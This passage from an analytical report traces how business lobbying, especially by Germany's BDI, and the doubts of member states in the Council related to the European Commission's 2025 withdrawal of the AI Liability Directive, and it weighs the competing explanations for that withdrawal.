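On 11 February 2025, ten weeks after the BDI's second paper, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive. The BDI had asked for this, but the withdrawal alone does not show that the BDI had access to the people who made the decision or changed what they decided.

### Lobbying in Berlin and Brussels

The BDI reported in the German Lobby Register that it had sent its paper to four federal ministries on 11 December 2024: justice, economic affairs, digital affairs and transport, and the environment ministry, which was also responsible for consumer protection. It wanted the federal government to argue in the Council against continuing the negotiations. The entry lists no recipients in the Bundestag and does not show whether any ministry replied. The BDI still listed the request in June 2026, eight months after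 the negotiations had ended.

It is unclear what the government thought of the request. No German position on the directive has turned up, and the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a compilation of written comments from fourteen countries dated 17 October, includes none from Germany. The BDI was asking the government to go against the German states, which had wanted to improve the proposal. The Bundesrat had supported the disclosure rule, and the Justizministerkonferenz, the conference of the states' justice ministers, had asked the federal justice minister to press for its working group's changes in Brussels.

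There is less evidence from Brussels. The BDI is listed in the EU Transparency Register, the public database of organisations that lobby the EU institutions, and its register number, 1771817758-48, appears on papers such as BDI's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Registered organisations declare their annual lobbying costs and staff. LobbyFacts' *Bundesvereinigung der Deutschen Arbeitgeberverbände e.V* covers the employers' confederation BDA, the BDI's partner in the July 2023 paper, and gives lobbying costs of between €1.75 million and €2 million in 2023 and the equivalent of 9.35 full-time lobbyists. It also lists 55 high-level meetings with the Commission. No comparable figures for the BDI were found, nor any record of it meeting the Commission about AI liability, though it may well have done so.

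Even complete spending figures would not show how much an organisation spent lobbying on a single directive, because it declares one total for all its EU lobbying. A list of meetings with their subjects would be more useful.

The BDI dated its paper 4 December 2024. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee discussed the proposal the next day, according to the Parliament's timeline of the file. The BDI may have chosen the date for that reason, but the timing does not show that any committee member read the paper.

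### What other business associations wanted

In *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (April 2023), BusinessEurope, the confederation to which the BDI belongs, asked legislators to finish the AI Act first, protect trade secrets and prevent "fishing expeditions". The BDI and BDA made similar demands three months later.

Unlike the BDI in 2024, BusinessEurope also cited the absence of court cases and called the concern behind the directive theoretical. It was also worried about investors who fund other people's lawsuits for profit. But it supported a fault-based regime for AI in principle, because it did not want companies with the same AI system to face different liability depending on the country. The BDI later put more weight on keeping the rules of evidence national.

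BusinessEurope had another reason to be patient with the AI Liability Directive, because it was trying to keep most AI out of the Product Liability Directive, whose strict liability it considered a heavier burden. It argued that strict liability should apply only to high-risk AI systems, since the AI Liability Directive would ease the burden of proof for all AI systems. The EU did not follow this advice, so the AI Liability Directive was no longer useful to business as a milder alternative. This may help to explain why the BDI stopped bargaining over the directive's wording, although its stated reason was that there was no legal gap.

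Bitkom had reached that conclusion two years before the BDI. On the day the Commission published the proposal, Bitkom (2022) welcomed its fault-based approach and its consideration for trade secrets, but criticised what it called a reversal of the burden of proof. Two months later, it wrote that it saw no gaps in existing law and no need for additional rules. It presented this as a long-held view, so the friendlier press release probably reflected relief that the Commission had not proposed strict liability.

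Like the consumer organisation vzbv, Bitkom asked how an injured person was supposed to know that a system was high-risk. It also objected that the training data a company had to disclose might contain the personal information or copyrighted work of people outside the lawsuit.

The German Insurance Association (GDV) was more cautious. In comments to the Commission in December 2022, GDV (2022) said a detailed assessment was possible only once the AI Act was final. It doubted that every kind of AI system needed easier rules of proof, and noted that autonomous vehicles and aircraft were already subject to strict liability and compulsory insurance. It suggested identifying particular applications where existing law systematically failed and writing rules for those. The BDI later suggested a similar approach, with targeted additions after a fresh evaluation.

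Disclosure also posed a separate problem for insurers. A request for documents made only to find out whether a claim exists is not yet a claim, so it would not trigger a company's liability insurance. GDV expected insured companies to demand cover anyway. It made this point about the draft Product Liability Directive and referred back to it when discussing the AI Liability Directive, which would have made the problem worse by letting people request evidence before suing.

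Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, went further once the other two laws were in place. In its *Updated key messages on AILD*, the federation called for the proposal to be withdrawn if it added nothing to those laws. It argued that there was no proof that the kinds of damage excluded from the Product Liability Directive would be central to future AI claims.

German businesses were not unanimous about the directive. In June 2024 the association of German AI companies called harmonised liability rules necessary now that the EU had adopted the AI Act, according to Lobbyregister's *Einführung der Europäische Richtlinie über KI-Haftung* (2024). But it opposed strict liability. Its members were likely defendants under the directive, so its support for common rules is good evidence that the BDI did not speak for every company that could be sued.

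Twelve associations made the most direct public demand for withdrawal on 29 January 2025, in MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). They included the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, several groups representing large technology companies, and trade groups for makers of medicines, medical devices and household appliances. Neither the BDI nor BusinessEurope signed, but the Czech industry confederation did, so the group was open to national federations. The BDI may have thought its own paper, published eight weeks earlier, was enough.

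Like the BDI, the twelve associations wanted the EU to test the Product Liability Directive in practice before adding more rules. They also feared that the AI Liability Directive would disrupt contracts that divide liability among companies in a supply chain. This worry had some basis. Although the proposal applied only to non-contractual claims, the Netherlands had told the Council that Dutch claimants can sometimes base the same claim on both contractual and non-contractual grounds.

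Their evidence that there was no legal gap was weaker. They wrote that the European Parliament's research service had confirmed the lack of evidence for a gap, but the finding they cited was a different criticism, that the Commission had not clearly explained how the directive would interact with other laws.

### Doubts in the Council

Before the BDI wrote to Berlin, most governments had already expressed major reservations about continuing with the directive. They did so at a meeting on 17 May 2024, according to France's comments in the compilation by the Council of the European Union. France still did not want to resume the negotiations.

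Denmark came closest to the BDI's position. It wanted the directive to cover only high-risk systems, and it warned of over-compliance seven weeks before the BDI did. Finland had seen no sign that existing remedies were insufficient.

Other governments complained that the directive would do too little for victims. Belgium found it too complicated for the benefit it offered and asked why people harmed by lower-risk AI systems should get less protection. Belgium thought specific rules for AI in the Product Liability Directive would have been more efficient. Latvia raised the possibility of strict liability, particularly for AI systems that the AI Act bans.

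The Netherlands supported the directive's aims and the idea of a presumption, but thought the presumption's conditions would make proof harder than it already was under Dutch law. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or it may have recognised the chair and the steering may have failed. The parents would struggle to show that the software was the cause, which they would have to do before they could use the presumption. The Dutch government proposed workshops on concrete cases to find out what problem the directive was meant to solve.

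Croatia, by contrast, agreed with the presumption as drafted and compared it to its own law on dangerous objects. Opposition to the text was wide, but part of it came from governments that wanted to help claimants more. A compromise that satisfied both Denmark and Belgium would have been difficult to write.

Hungary, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2024, cut Article 4 down drastically in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024), dated 25 October. It removed the distinction between high-risk and other systems, the list of AI Act breaches that could trigger the presumption, and the provision that let a defendant avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant could get enough evidence.

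This draft would have been easier for claimants to use and considerably worse for the BDI, which wanted a narrower presumption. The BDI may not have seen the draft, since in December it was still asking for clarification of "excessively difficult", a condition Hungary had deleted.

The shorter text did not win governments over. *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that a large share of them saw no added value in the directive at a meeting on 11 November. France, Italy and Denmark were particularly vocal in trying to stop it. Some governments asked whether it made sense to wait until overlapping laws applied, which the BDI recommended three weeks later. Italy had sounded more flexible in its written comments, where it was willing to keep a presumption as long as it did not become disguised strict liability.

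Germany's vote could still have mattered. The Council would have decided by qualified majority, and at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block such a decision. France, Italy and Denmark together have about 30%, so Germany alone could have completed a blocking minority. But so many other governments were sceptical that the three may not have needed Germany.

### From the announcement to the formal withdrawal

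Poland, which had taken over the Council presidency in January 2025, nevertheless wanted to continue work on the directive. The Parliament's lead negotiator was Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). Agence Europe's *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus* reports that his assistant published a timetable on 21 January. Voss would open a six-week consultation on 3 February and present a draft on 4 June. The full Parliament would have voted in February 2026.

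In a European Parliament debate covered in Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, the Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive, while a Liberal member called it "profoundly unnecessary". She said that many stakeholders wanted it withdrawn because current law covered every known case. Industry's argument had evidently reached the Parliament, though any of a dozen associations could have made it there.

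The Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, giving "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason, as quoted by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. The decision was not yet final. According to Kroet's *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*, Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said the Commission could be persuaded to keep a listed proposal if the Parliament and the Council stressed that they could do extensive work on it.

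The Parliament's internal market committee, by contrast, called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. According to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the groups behind this opinion included Voss's own EPP, the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots. Sasdelli dates the opinion to 24 February, but the Parliament's timeline puts it in May. Both dates fall after the Commission's announcement, so the opinion cannot have caused it, though the Commission may have known the groups' views beforehand.

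The withdrawal appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025. The Parliament could have challenged it before the European Court of Justice, but Frattone had written on Verfassungsblog that the Court would probably uphold the decision unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately. An overwhelming majority of the legal affairs committee voted against a challenge, according to MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*. In April 2026 the Parliament's timeline still listed no replacement.

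### Why the Commission gave up

The Commission attributed the withdrawal to deadlock, and this explanation has the best evidence behind it. Sasdelli reports that a week after the announcement, Ioana Mazilescu, an official in the Commission's justice department, told the internal market committee that the main reason was the difficulty of the file. This is believable given the governments' comments.

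Deadlock explains why the directive was unlikely to pass soon, but not why the Commission decided to withdraw it in February 2025. Most governments had already expressed reservations in May 2024, and the Commission still updated the proposal that July. By February, the legislators had worked on the updated text for only about half a year.

A change in the Commission's priorities probably explains the withdrawal. The Commission presented the work programme as a way to reduce administrative burdens, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had just promised at the AI Action Summit in Paris to "cut red tape". The proposal was disputed and had little support in the Council, which made it easy to drop. The twelve business associations had told policymakers that withdrawal would fit the simplification agenda, citing Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. This makes it hard to separate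 the effect of lobbying from the Commission's own agenda.

US pressure is a weaker explanation. Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's digital rules at the Paris summit, and the Commission announced the withdrawal almost immediately afterwards. Frattone accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the directive's prospects were already poor. The speech itself can hardly have been decisive, since the Commission is unlikely to have rewritten its annual programme at such short notice. American officials might have raised their objections privately beforehand, but no evidence of that has emerged.

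Voss told IAPP that the withdrawal was probably due to "pressure from industry lobbyists" and accused the Commission of caving in to Big Tech. Other supporters of the directive in the Parliament also blamed the technology industry. Voss knew the file well, but the Commission had just withdrawn a directive he supported, and he didn't point to a particular meeting or document. The joint statement does show that industry groups publicly demanded withdrawal two weeks before the Commission announced it.

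Neither Voss's remarks nor the accounts by IAPP, Kroet, Sasdelli and Frattone mention the BDI. The timing also makes it less likely that the federation played a decisive role. Most governments had reservations more than six months before the BDI's December paper, and some had raised the paper's main arguments in the Council by 11 November. The BDI could have lobbied earlier in private or through BusinessEurope, but BusinessEurope's key demands in 2023 did not include withdrawal.

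The BDI, which represents German carmakers and machine builders, had asked for the withdrawal, and this also conflicts with Voss's view that businesses lost from it. He said that the Commission had thrown European businesses "under the bus" along with consumers, and he told Kroet that 27 national systems would suffocate European start-ups and smaller firms. Peter Craddock, a lawyer who commented on the withdrawal for IAPP, thought that differences between national liability rules do not usually lead to very different outcomes. If he is right, the BDI's members lost little by not getting common rules, and they avoided the disclosure orders.
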